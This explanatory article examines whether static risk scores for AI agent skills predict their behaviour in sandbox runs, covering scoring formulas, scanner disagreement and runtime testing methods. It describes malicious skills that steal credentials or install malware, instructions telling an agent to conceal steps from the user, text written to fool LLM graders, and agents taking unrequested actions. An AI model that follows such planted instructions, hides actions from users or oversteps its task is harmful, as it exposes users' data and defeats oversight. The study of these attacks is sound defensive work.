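# Does Static Analysis of Agent Skill Code Predict How It Behaves in a Sandbox?

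## What is scanned, what is run, and what "predict" means

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. The agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, read and write files, and reach the network. Each skill covers one kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms or deploying a website. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December, according to its post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites one crawl that found 15,082 skills on a single marketplace in December 2025 and another that found 73,193 there a month later.

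Anyone can publish a skill, and one that looks harmless can be malicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, describe a "GIF Creator" skill, presented as an image converter, that security researchers at Cato CTRL used to silently download and run ransomware. Marketplaces and companies therefore screen skills, and the quick way to do this is to read the files without running them. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, scored 138,133 skills at 142 per second, which takes about a quarter of an hour, but they covered only each skill's main instruction file. Running skills takes far longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran skills in isolated containers with a 60-second limit and invoked them several times with varying inputs. If reading the files predicted how skills behave when run, most of the runs would be unnecessary.

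### Inside a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file begins with metadata, called frontmatter, that gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. The author's instructions for the agent follow as free text. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request matches a description, the model reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens other files only as the task requires them. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that Claude, the company's model, runs scripts from the command line and receives only their output, so the code never enters its context. The model has therefore usually not read the scripts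 it runs. A scanner that covers every file reads code that the agent never sees. If a harmful script prints "Validation passed", even an agent that is good at judging suspicious instructions has little evidence of a problem.

In some products, a command can run without the model deciding to run it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs specially marked shell commands in a skill's text and replaces them with their output before the model receives the instructions.

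A skill has no account or permissions of its own. Its instructions and scripts take effect inside the user's session, with the files, network access and credentials that the agent already has. According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill grants it authority to direct the agent, but no privilege that the session lacked. In Claude Code, the optional `allowed-tools` field in a skill's frontmatter lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, and every other tool stays available.

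The real limits on what a skill can do lie outside the skill. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, Claude Code enforces the user's permission rules itself and does not leave them to the model. Network access also depends on the product. Skills that run through the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, have none, while skills in Claude Code have the same access as any other program on the user's computer. A skill that uploads a file will therefore fail through the API and succeed in Claude Code, even though its files are the same.

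### Running a script and running a skill

"We ran the skill" can describe two different experiments. A tester can execute a bundled script directly with a chosen input. The script's behaviour then depends on the code, the input and the environment, so a second run with all three unchanged will repeat the first unless the script uses randomness or the clock. Alternatively, the tester can give an agent a task, let it load the skill, and record what happens. In that case a model chooses which steps to take, and it may follow the instructions exactly, skip a step, write its own code instead of using the script, or refuse.

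The agent's choices make the record of such a run variable and incomplete. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) notes that its executing agent decides which permitted actions to attempt, so the evidence may differ between runs, and a single run without a malicious action does not show that a skill is benign. Some runs barely test the skill. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills whose behaviour was checked by running them, the listed reasons for failed checks include the agent never invoking the skill and a syntax error stopping the script.

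Running a skill's scripts directly and running the skill with an agent can each reveal harm that the other misses. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that writes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No file in the skill refers to the script, and their agent runs never invoked it, but direct execution can reach it. An agent run can reveal harm that involves no script, as when plain-language instructions lead the agent to send off a file with its own tools. The result of an agent run also depends on more than the skill. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents cope with malicious third-party skills, concludes that static analysis cannot establish whether a particular combination of model, surrounding software and environment will handle such a skill safely. *SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds the task to that list, since the same skill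 may be benign for one task and unsafe for another.

For someone about to install a skill, the second experiment is the comparison that matters. In this kind of sandbox run, an agent runs the whole skill in an isolated environment that records processes, file changes, network traffic and the agent's tool calls. Testers often plant decoy credentials, which are fake keys used only to detect theft.

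Static analysis means examining files without running them. It may apply fixed rules (such as searching for code that downloads a program and immediately executes it), trace data from where a script obtains a value to where that value leaves the machine, or have a language model read the skill and report what looks wrong. A static risk score summarizes the findings as a number or a level. Chen and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 100, with five levels from "safe" to "critical", and they treat 25 and above as a detection. Different tools use different weights to calculate their scores.

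Whether the number should measure threat or exposure is not fully settled. Threat is evidence that a skill is meant to do harm, while exposure is how much damage its capabilities would allow, whatever the author intended. Pandey and colleagues, who call exposure "risk", scored the two separately on 6,309 marketplace skills. At the two highest levels of exposure, they judged 1,306 skills benign and flagged 315 as suspicious or malicious. A tool that scores exposure and one that scores threat would give most of those 1,306 skills very different scores, and both could be correct.

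### A skill that uploads a report

A small example, adapted from a hypothetical case in Pandey and colleagues, brings the difficulty out. A company has a skill for filing weekly reports. The instructions in SKILL.md direct the agent to run a Python script, and the heart of the script is three lines:

```python
report = open("weekly-report.md").read()
token = os.environ["REPORTS_TOKEN"]
requests.post(DESTINATION, data=report, headers={"Authorization": token})
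```

The script reads a local file. It takes an access token, which works like a password, from an environment variable, a named value that a computer makes available to running programs. Then it sends the report to an outside service, with the token to prove that the sender has an account there. This is normal and proper for programs that use online services.

If only the value of `DESTINATION` changes, to the address of an attacker's server, the same three lines send the attacker both the report and the token. The difference between the two versions depends on whether the user authorised that destination, how sensitive the report is and what the token gives access to, none of which you can tell from the code. A list of approved addresses would catch this simple version of the theft, but not an attacker who collects the data through an account at a well-known service.

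So a scanner has good grounds to flag the honest version. Two of the patterns that Liu and colleagues search for in *Do Not Mention This to the User* are access to environment variables that commonly hold keys and tokens, and web requests that send potentially sensitive data to external domains. The report uploader would seem to match both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a match can be ambiguous. Access to environment variables, for example, may be ordinary configuration or covert theft, so they also ran the skills that their patterns had picked out.

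However, the run alone can't show whether the skill is malicious. If the testers fill `REPORTS_TOKEN` with a decoy, the honest report uploader will send a decoy credential to an outside server, which is one of the signs that sent a skill to manual review in the same study. The reviewers then compared what the skill did with what its documentation described, and this comparison would clear the uploader. A static score and a sandbox run can therefore both flag the uploader and wrongly suggest that its author is malicious.

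### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures recur in every evaluation of a scanner. The counts below are invented: a tool screens 1,000 skills, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful skills that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are harmful, 40 of 135, or about 30%. The base rate is the share of all skills that are harmful, 5%.

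Precision is low compared with the other figures because harmless skills are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber most of the harmful ones. Precision measured on one population therefore doesn't apply to another with a different share of harmful skills. Truong-Le and colleagues tested Cisco's Skill Scanner, an open-source tool, on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. In its default configuration, it had a recall of 0.91 and flagged 33 of the benign skills, giving a precision of about 69%. If the same recall and false-positive rate held in a marketplace where 5% of skills are harmful, precision would drop to about 8%, or eleven to twelve false alarms for each harmful skill caught.

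Nobody knows the true base rate of malicious skills. Pandey and colleagues classified 5.4% of their sample as suspicious or malicious by applying thresholds to scores from AI models. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills out of 98,380 (0.16%) after sandbox runs and manual review. They ran only the skills that static analysis had already marked as suspicious, so 0.16% is closer to a lower bound than an estimate.

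The table also assumes that someone knows which skills are harmful. Testing whether a score predicts behaviour means relabelling the columns "misbehaved in the sandbox" and "did not". The arithmetic stays the same but the meaning changes, because a flagged skill that does not misbehave in the sandbox may be a false alarm by the scanner or a harmful skill that the run missed.

### Three things "predict" can mean

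A claim that static scores predict sandbox behaviour might be any of three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

"Predict" may mean that the static score and the sandbox run flag the same skills. Raw agreement between them can be high just because misbehaviour is rare. If 5% of skills misbehave, a scanner that flags nothing agrees with the run 95% of the time, so a serious comparison needs a statistic that allows for chance.

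"Predict" may mean that skills with higher scores behave worse, which is a claim about ranking. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful skill scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for their score, but at their threshold of 25 it caught only 62% of the malicious skills in the same test, so a good ranking does not guarantee good decisions at a particular threshold. They labelled a skill malicious if they had planted an attack in it or written it as an attack, whether or not it misbehaved when an agent ran it. An AUC based on such labels shows that a score can find planted attacks, but not that it ranks skills by how they behave.

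The strongest claim is replacement, that the score is reliable enough for a marketplace to skip the run. This depends on how many harmful skills the tool fails to flag. In the invented table, 10 of the 865 unflagged skills are harmful, or 1.2%, down from 5% before screening. Whether that improvement suffices depends on what one bad skill could do on the machines in question. Scanners have done worse in tests on actual malicious material. In *AgentTrap*, the best existing scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks, so a marketplace that relied on it alone would have let the other 41 through. Replacement can also be partial, since a very high score might justify refusing a skill without a run even where a low score does not justify approving one.

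A theorem limits how far static analysis can replace a sandbox run. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program will upload a file, and give it a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then uploads a file if the calculation ends. A correct answer would reveal whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can find that out. But the theorem is about all possible programs and an analyser that is never wrong. It permits analysers that sometimes answer "cannot tell" or err on the side of caution, and it does not establish how often a score will be wrong about the skills that people actually publish. Few honest authors have any reason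 to hide an upload behind an endless calculation, but an attacker might, and the error rate can only be found by measuring it on the real mixture of honest and malicious skills.

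## How a static risk score is produced

To produce a static risk score, a tool first lists what it finds in a skill's files. The tool's designers decide how many points each finding is worth, how the points combine, and what total triggers a warning. These decisions can matter as much as the findings, since two tools may detect the same line of code in a skill and only one of them raise a warning.

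### Five stages and a weighted sum

Chen and colleagues' tool, SkillsMetric, examines a skill in five stages. The first measures pattern density, using more than 50 search patterns to find risky constructs such as `exec`, which runs text as code, or the paths where computers usually keep credentials. Each pattern has its own weight, and the tool adjusts the result for content length, so a single dangerous command counts for less in a long skill than in a short one.

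The second stage looks for statistical anomalies. The tool measures the content's entropy (how unpredictable it is), how far it compresses, and three similar properties, then compares them with typical values from benign skills. An encrypted program hidden in a skill should stand out because encrypted data look close to random, while prose and ordinary code are repetitive.

The third stage traces data through the code, looking for a source, a transformation and a sink, which is the point where the data leaves. A script with all three gets the maximum value, such as one that reads a credential, encodes it in base64 (a way of writing any data as plain characters) and sends it over the web.

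The fourth stage checks which packages the code imports. Many harmless programs use `os`, `base64` or `urllib`, but together they let a program read local data, encode it and send it over the network. The tool compares such combinations with those in benign skills. The fifth stage looks for mismatches between the capabilities SKILL.md declares and what the code does, such as a skill described as a text formatter that opens network connections.

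The score is a weighted sum of the five values, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

```
score = 0.15 × pattern density
      + 0.20 × statistical anomaly
      + 0.30 × data flow
      + 0.15 × unusual imports
      + 0.10 × capability mismatch
      + bonus
```

The weights add up to 0.90, which leaves room for a bonus of 5 points when two stages flag the same skill and 10 points when three or more do. The statistical stage doesn't count towards the bonus, because encoded content typically sets off the pattern stage too. A total below 10 is rated "safe", 10 to 24 "low", 25 to 44 "medium", 45 to 69 "high", and 70 or more "critical".

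Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand after looking at how each stage responded to benign and malicious samples. Data flow has the largest weight because complete chains are rare in benign code, and capability mismatch has the smallest because skill authors declare capabilities inconsistently. They add the stage scores rather than multiply them because many attacks leave traces in only one or two stages, and a single zero would make the whole product zero.

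A complete data-flow chain is worth 30 points, which is enough to cross the warning line of 25 by itself. No other stage can do this. For example, a skill that scores the maximum for pattern density and nothing elsewhere gets 15 points and the label "low".

### Scoring the report uploader

The skill that uploads a weekly report is used here as an example of how the formula works. The stage values in this table are plausible assumptions for its script, not SkillsMetric output.

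| Stage | Weight | Assumed value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | 0.15 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Statistical anomaly | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Data flow | 0.30 | 60 | 18.0 |
| Unusual imports | 0.15 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Capability mismatch | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Bonus (patterns and data flow both respond) | | | 5.0 |
| Total | | | 31.5 |

The uploader is rated medium risk, which counts as a detection. Data flow gets 60 rather than 100 because the script sends its data without encoding it first, so the chain lacks its middle step. The 60 is a guess, and if it were 35, the total would be 24 and the skill would pass. If the programmer encoded the report in base64, as some web services require, the chain would be complete and the total would be 43.5, even if no other stage changed.

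However, as Chen and colleagues describe the five stages, none should produce a different value if an attacker put their own server's address in `DESTINATION`, so the malicious version would score 31.5, the same as the honest uploader.

### Points per finding

NVIDIA's free scanner, *SkillSpector*, uses a simpler formula. According to the documentation in its code repository, a critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3. On a scale that ends at 100, it recommends "safe" up to 20 points, "caution" from 21 to 50, and "do not install" above 50. A later copy of the documentation from NVIDIA lists 68 patterns instead of 64 but keeps the same points and bands.

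Help Net Security's *SkillSpector*, a news article about the tool, matches the repository on all of this. It notes that two high-severity findings in a skill with a Python script are enough for a "do not install" recommendation. The formula gives them a score of (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65. Without a script, the same findings score exactly 50, and the recommendation is "caution". NVIDIA cites research in which skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have vulnerabilities. That supports giving skills with scripts a higher risk score, but it doesn't explain why the multiplier is 1.3.

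The repository's sample report shows a score of 78 for a skill with a script and two high-severity findings, but the formula gives 65. The documentation's table of patterns also lists one of those findings, sending data to an outside address, as medium severity, which would lower the formula's score to 45.5 and the recommendation to "caution". The sample may be a mock-up, but anyone comparing SkillSpector scores with sandbox results should take the scores from the program and record its version, instead of recalculating them from the published points.

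SkillSpector would probably rate the report uploader as riskier than SkillsMetric would. SkillSpector has a critical rule for credentials that flow to the network and a high-severity rule for file contents that flow there. If only these two rules match, the uploader scores 75 points before the multiplier and 97.5 after it, which is close to SkillSpector's maximum. On the assumed values, SkillsMetric would rate the uploader a medium risk.

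A second pass may then lower the score. A language model reviews the flagged code in context and drops findings it classifies as false alarms, which NVIDIA says raises precision to about 87%. This pass needs access to a model, and users can switch it off. They can also have SkillSpector leave findings they have already accepted out of the score. Two people using the same version of SkillSpector can therefore get different scores for the same skill without either making a mistake.

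### A language model as the scorer

Other systems have a language model do the scoring itself. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a model reads the whole skill and grades it from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: how easily outside text could change what the skill does, how sensitive its data are, how hard its actions are to undo, how far damage could spread, and how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others.

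The formula for combining the grades, which *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains, is again a weighted sum:

```
score = (2 × outside text + 1.5 × data + 1.5 × irreversibility
         + 2 × spread + 2 × combination) / 2.7
```

Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, the skill windows-control, with grades of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 3 in that order, gets 21.5 / 2.7, or 8.0, which is "high". Sensitive data and irreversible actions have lower weights because they make an attack worse but do not give an attacker a way in. That is reasonable but not based on measurement, and someone who cared mostly about deleted files could reasonably weight irreversibility highest.

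A model that reads everything can use evidence that fixed rules miss, such as an upload destination that has no connection with the company or an instruction that the agent keep quiet about a step. But the five dimensions mostly measure how much damage a skill could do, so even an honest uploader with a powerful token should get a high risk grade. In the *Benchmarking* paper's own system, a "suspicious" score sends a skill to a sandbox, and only a record of harmful behaviour there can make the verdict "malicious".

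The score also depends on which model does the grading. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) used three models to grade skill files on a scale from 0 to 10. The strictest and most lenient models differed by about 1.5 points but ranked the skills in largely the same order. These were not security scores, but if risk scores vary as much, changing the model could move many skills across a fixed warning threshold without changing their ranking. A malicious author can also write text meant to manipulate the model into giving a good grade, and NVIDIA includes protections against this in the prompt for its second pass.

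### Points are not probabilities

Each of the three scores is a sum of point values that people chose. So a SkillSpector score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of harm, and a skill that scores 40 on SkillsMetric is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 20.

To turn points into probabilities, someone would have to collect many skills whose behaviour is known and count how many were harmful at each score. Chen and colleagues leave this calibration for later work. They set the weights by hand so that a reviewer can see what each stage contributed, and because weights learned from their 266 malicious samples might have fitted those samples too closely. A calibration, like a precision figure, would hold only where the base rate of harmful skills was similar.

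Even a well-calibrated score for a skill would not account for the task it is used for. *STARS* (2026) therefore distinguishes what a skill can do in general from the risk of a particular use. It estimates general capability from permissions, keywords and provenance, while the risk of a particular use also depends on the user's request and what the agent has done so far.

### The scores of 138,133 real skills

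Most skills score very low on SkillsMetric. Chen and colleagues scored 138,133 skills and found a median of 2.58 and a 95th percentile of 16.77. The tool rated 82.4% safe and 15.9% low. It flagged 2,414 skills, or 1.75%, and rated 0.004% (five or six skills) critical.

Chen and colleagues chose the warning line of 25 based on this distribution, so that it would sit well above most ordinary skills. The 1.75% flag rate therefore reflects where they drew the line at least as much as what the skills contain. When they inspected the top scorers by hand, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing, which need dangerous-looking code to work.

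The scan also covered only SKILL.md, because GitHub limits how fast anyone can download the other files. The uploader's SKILL.md just tells the agent to run a script, so it would probably have scored near the bottom of the risk scale, whatever the script did. How many skills this affects depends on the marketplace. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found at least one script in 44.1% of skills on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from two other marketplaces and GitHub.

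Chen and colleagues call 1.75% a lower bound on the prevalence of risky content. This is fair for content that merely looks risky, because a scan that included the scripts would very likely flag more. In their labelled test, where a fifth of the benign skills came with scripts, the tool flagged about 4.8% of benign skills at the same threshold, as calculated from the reported precision and recall. But 1.75% is not a lower bound on the prevalence of malicious skills, since nearly all of the 2,414 flagged skills could be harmless.

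### Three scanners on the same skills

Holzbauer and colleagues report that marketplaces scanning their own skills flag very different shares of them: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces hold different skills and use different scanners, so these figures alone don't measure how much the scanners disagree.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing three scanners on the same collection, the latest public versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. OpenClaw says it now scans thousands of published events a day, so the signals come from a system in regular use.

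The first scanner, VirusTotal, collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses. It mainly detects known malware in bundled files. The second, which Koc and colleagues call "static analysis", searches text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. ClawHub uses the third, SkillSpector, to assess a skill's instructions and declared capabilities with the help of a language model. None of the three runs the skill with an agent.

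VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, the pattern scanner 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. They rarely flagged the same ones:

| Flagged by | Skills | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| Pattern scanner and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Pattern scanner only | 805 | 1.19% |
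| All three | 468 | 0.69% |
| VirusTotal and pattern scanner | 118 | 0.17% |

Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had only one. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues calculated the overlap, which is the percentage of skills flagged by either scanner that were flagged by both. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The overlap was 6.5% for VirusTotal and the pattern scanner (kappa 0.054), 9.4% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector (kappa 0.045), and 10.4% for the pattern scanner and SkillSpector (kappa 0.082).

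Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the scanners flag skills. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as the pattern scanner. Even if it had flagged all 4,434 skills that the pattern scanner flagged, their kappa would have been only about 0.14. It flagged 79% of them, so the actual kappa of 0.082 understates their agreement. Flag rates don't explain the disagreement between VirusTotal and the pattern scanner, which flag at similar rates and could have reached a kappa of about 0.9. Both flagged the same 586 skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

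### Why the scanners might differ

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what each scanner inspects. As evidence, they compare the scanners' results with ClawHub's own verdicts. A language model (GPT-5.5 for nearly all skills) produces those verdicts using the scanners' results and the skill's origin and moderation history.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
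|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. According to the researchers, malicious skills tend to carry malware in bundled files, which antivirus engines scan. Suspicious skills tend to claim too much authority or disclose too little, and detecting that requires reading the instructions.

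The explanation is plausible, but this table is weak support for it. The model that gave the verdicts received the scanners' results as input, so a VirusTotal detection may have contributed to the "malicious" verdict it appears to match. Koc and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that SkillSpector and the verdict may agree because both rely on language models. The published data contain no human verdicts.

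According to NVIDIA's documentation, SkillSpector scans every file in a skill and includes signatures of known malware, yet it had no findings for 192 of the 206 malicious skills. Koc and colleagues say one of the scanner's blind spots was bundled code that it did not scan. If that is the reason, the 6.8% detection rate reflects how ClawHub used SkillSpector in May 2026, and the tool might do much better if it were given every file.

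The scores fit the distinction between threat and exposure quite well. SkillSpector's average score was 22.1 for clean skills and 59.3 for suspicious ones, so the score is somewhat informative about the verdict. But some clean skills scored the maximum of 100. One of them uses the login from the user's desktop app to copy their meeting notes to local files, and openly discloses this. NVIDIA's bands would rate this skill "do not install", but ClawHub treats the score as a description of what the user is accepting and allows the skill.

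Findings labelled "data exfiltration", the category closest to what the report uploader does, are only slightly more common among skills judged suspicious than among those judged clean. Koc and colleagues counted 1,196 among clean skills and 996 among suspicious ones, which works out to 2.9% and 3.9% of each group. Findings of dangerous code execution distinguish the two groups much better, at 0.7% and 5.2%.

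*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a later study from outside the two organisations, also found wide disagreement. Xiong and Zhang collected ClawHub's listings in June and compared VirusTotal with a pattern scanner and a scanner based on a language model. The three did not all agree on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all assessed, or 38%. Xiong and Zhang are more cautious about the reason. Little overlap may mean that the scanners find different real problems or that some of them are often wrong, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

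### Which static score?

These disagreements limit how well both scanners could match the results of any sandbox test. Suppose someone ran all 67,453 skills in a sandbox and marked each one as misbehaving or not. VirusTotal and SkillSpector gave opposite answers on 31,509 of them, so one of the two would disagree with the sandbox result on each of those. At least one scanner would therefore disagree with the sandbox on 15,755 skills or more, which is 23% of the collection. The two scanners could not both agree with the sandbox on more than about 77% of the skills.

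Both scanners could still be useful if they predict different behaviors. VirusTotal might be good at picking out skills that install malware, and SkillSpector at picking out those that lead an agent to use more access than the task needs. A sandbox study that counts both behaviors as a single outcome would make each scanner look worse than it is.

OpenClaw has released a command-line tool that combines the scanners, with a language model as judge. OpenClaw says its ClawHub paper found that this works better than any single scanner. The paper doesn't support that claim, because Koc and colleagues measured whether the scanners agreed with each other and explicitly did not measure whether they were correct. The combined score therefore still needs to be tested, as the individual scores do.

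"The static score" can refer to different quantities, so a claim about it needs to specify the tool and its version, the files it read, whether a language model took part and which one, and the threshold. The choice of files can matter more than the formula. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with its GitHub repository and checked whether the surrounding project explained what the skill did. With those extra files considered, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. However, they didn't run any of the skills, and a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious one.

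## How runtime behaviour is recorded and scored

Running a skill with an agent involves at least as many choices as scoring its files, and two testers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same skill. The tester picks a task and an agent, plants decoy credentials, sets limits on time and network access, and records what happens. Ideally, the tester then repeats the task without the skill before judging the record.

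### Choosing a task and an agent

The tester needs a prompt that will lead the agent to load the skill. *MalSkillBench* words each prompt to match the skill's advertised purpose. This shows what would happen to an ordinary user, but it can miss harm that depends on an unusual request or a particular file.

*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) aims its tasks at the suspicious parts of a skill. It builds a security profile from a language model's analysis and a static scanner's findings, then uses the profile to write tasks and set up the files, fake credentials and saved data they need. These runs should reach more of the harmful code. But the profile also guides how the results are judged, so a static score may agree with them partly because similar static findings went into both.

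Truong-Le and colleagues used a more cautious prompt. They told the agent to treat the skill's instructions as untrusted, use harmless dummy inputs, and skip any unsafe step and record why. Their runs therefore show more about what the agent judged dangerous than about what would have happened to a user.

The choice of model also affects the results. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* used GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, for its sandbox runs. An attack with many steps could look harmless because the model was too weak to complete it. A stronger model would be more likely to complete the attack, but perhaps also more likely to recognise it and refuse.

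### Decoys, network access and time

Decoy credentials have to be where harmful code would look for them. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that copy harmful code into skills they write for themselves, gave each run a new home directory with fake credentials for SSH (a way of logging in to other computers), Amazon's cloud service and Docker. It also added environment variables that looked like secrets. The harmful code sent its requests to a server on the same machine, which logged them, so nothing it stole left the computer.

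This works well when researchers control the attack, because they can set its destination. A skill from a marketplace comes with its own address, and the tester has to decide whether to let it connect. Cutting off the network is safest, but then a skill that needs to download a program or use an online service will stop early. In a test by Chen and colleagues, 30 of 266 runs failed because of network isolation. *Runtime Skill Audit* partly avoids this problem by replacing missing applications with simple mock versions, such as a Gmail command, so that the skill can keep running.

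A short time limit can also hide harm. *MalSkillBench* allows 360 seconds for each run, and Truong-Le and colleagues allow 300. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 20 minutes for each of 77 ordinary tasks that came with skills. In the same agent software, the median task took 103 seconds with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, released in July 2026, and 413 seconds with Z.ai's glm-5.3-flash, released in August. A six-minute limit would have cut off at least half of the slower model's tasks and missed any harm in their later steps.

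### Recording what happened

An agent logs its commands and their results, but not what happens inside a script. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a citation-checking skill to which an attacker has added a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's log contains a single command that finished without an error, but the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) show a program opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an outside server. The script also checks the citations as the user expects, so the result looks normal.

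For this reason, testers usually record from outside the agent. *MalSkillBench* traces system calls by the agent and every process it starts, and watches for file changes. Truong-Le and colleagues also capture network traffic and compare the file system before and after the run. Bühler and colleagues start recording only once the environment is ready, so installing software for the test doesn't count as the agent's behaviour.

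Fixed rules can then pick out suspicious system calls. Bühler and colleagues use rules that flag calls that read credentials, change files outside the working folder, run programs from untrusted places or gain privileges, or connect to hosts the tester hasn't approved. In tests with recent models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, these rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

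System calls are much less useful for detecting attacks that work through language. If a skill's instructions lead an agent to put false claims in its answers, the agent may open the same files and contact the same servers as it would with a benign skill. To catch the false claims, a person or another language model has to read the answers.

### Separating the skill from the agent's habits

Agents often do things that no skill told them to do. Bühler and colleagues looked at tasks where all three of an agent's runs passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent did something unrelated to the task, and in 17% it didn't use the skill's guidance.

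A control run with the same task and agent but no skill can show which behaviour comes from the agent. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) checks static findings by running the skill, and separates the skill's events from those of the sandbox setup and the agent's software.

One control run may not be enough, because agents vary from run to run. Bühler and colleagues ran glm-5.3-flash three times on a citation-checking task with an honest skill, and it passed all nine tests each time. Only in the third run did the agent also search Bing and DuckDuckGo, which the skill doesn't prescribe. A tester who compared only that run with a control run that had no such searches would have blamed the skill for them.

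Bühler and colleagues measure this variation by comparing the commands, files and hosts in each pair of runs. A similarity of 1 means two runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 means they had none in common. The three citation runs scored 0.64. Across all 77 tasks, runs of the same task with gpt-5.6-terra averaged 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that mixed two different tasks. So a difference between one run with a skill and one without it may just be the agent's usual variation.

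The next three procedures link behaviour to the skill in other ways.

### MalSkillBench: confirming a planted attack

*MalSkillBench* tests malicious skills written by a language model. Each skill comes with a list of signs that would show the attack worked, such as a web address, a file path or a command. The system installs the skill in a container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, gives the agent a task and records the run.

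The first check searches the record for the expected signs. In the second, GPT-5.4-mini reads the evidence and judges whether the expected behaviour occurred. A skill passes if the first check finds a sign or GPT-5.4-mini confirms a behaviour with confidence of at least 0.7. The paper doesn't name the model that drove OpenCode, so its results can't be tied to a particular executing model.

Attacks in code passed 94.5% of the time, attacks split between code and instructions 91.9%, and attacks written entirely as instructions 75.8%. When a skill failed, the system sent a description of the failure to the model that wrote it and requested another version, up to three times. It discarded 543 of 3,757 candidates. Some of these contained broken code, but others were meant to be harmful and showed no harm when an agent ran them, which would have made them very useful for testing static scores.

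For attacks in instructions, a skill also passes if the agent recognises the attack and refuses, on the reasoning that a refusal shows the skill contains something a careful agent would object to. This makes sense for collecting malicious skills, but the paper says the malicious behaviour in its generated samples "fires" in the sandbox, which is not true of refused attacks. A test of whether a static score predicts behaviour should count those runs separately.

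The full collection has 3,944 malicious skills, of which 3,214 passed the sandbox checks. Two researchers reviewed most of the rest by hand, 703 skills from public registries. The researchers tested static scanners on the whole collection plus 4,000 benign skills. Sentry's Skill Scanner with a language model did best overall, flagging 98.4% of the malicious skills but also 937 (23.4%) of the benign ones. VirusTotal flagged only 21.6% of all malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 from public registries. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703, and most of them delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, which antivirus engines recognise well.

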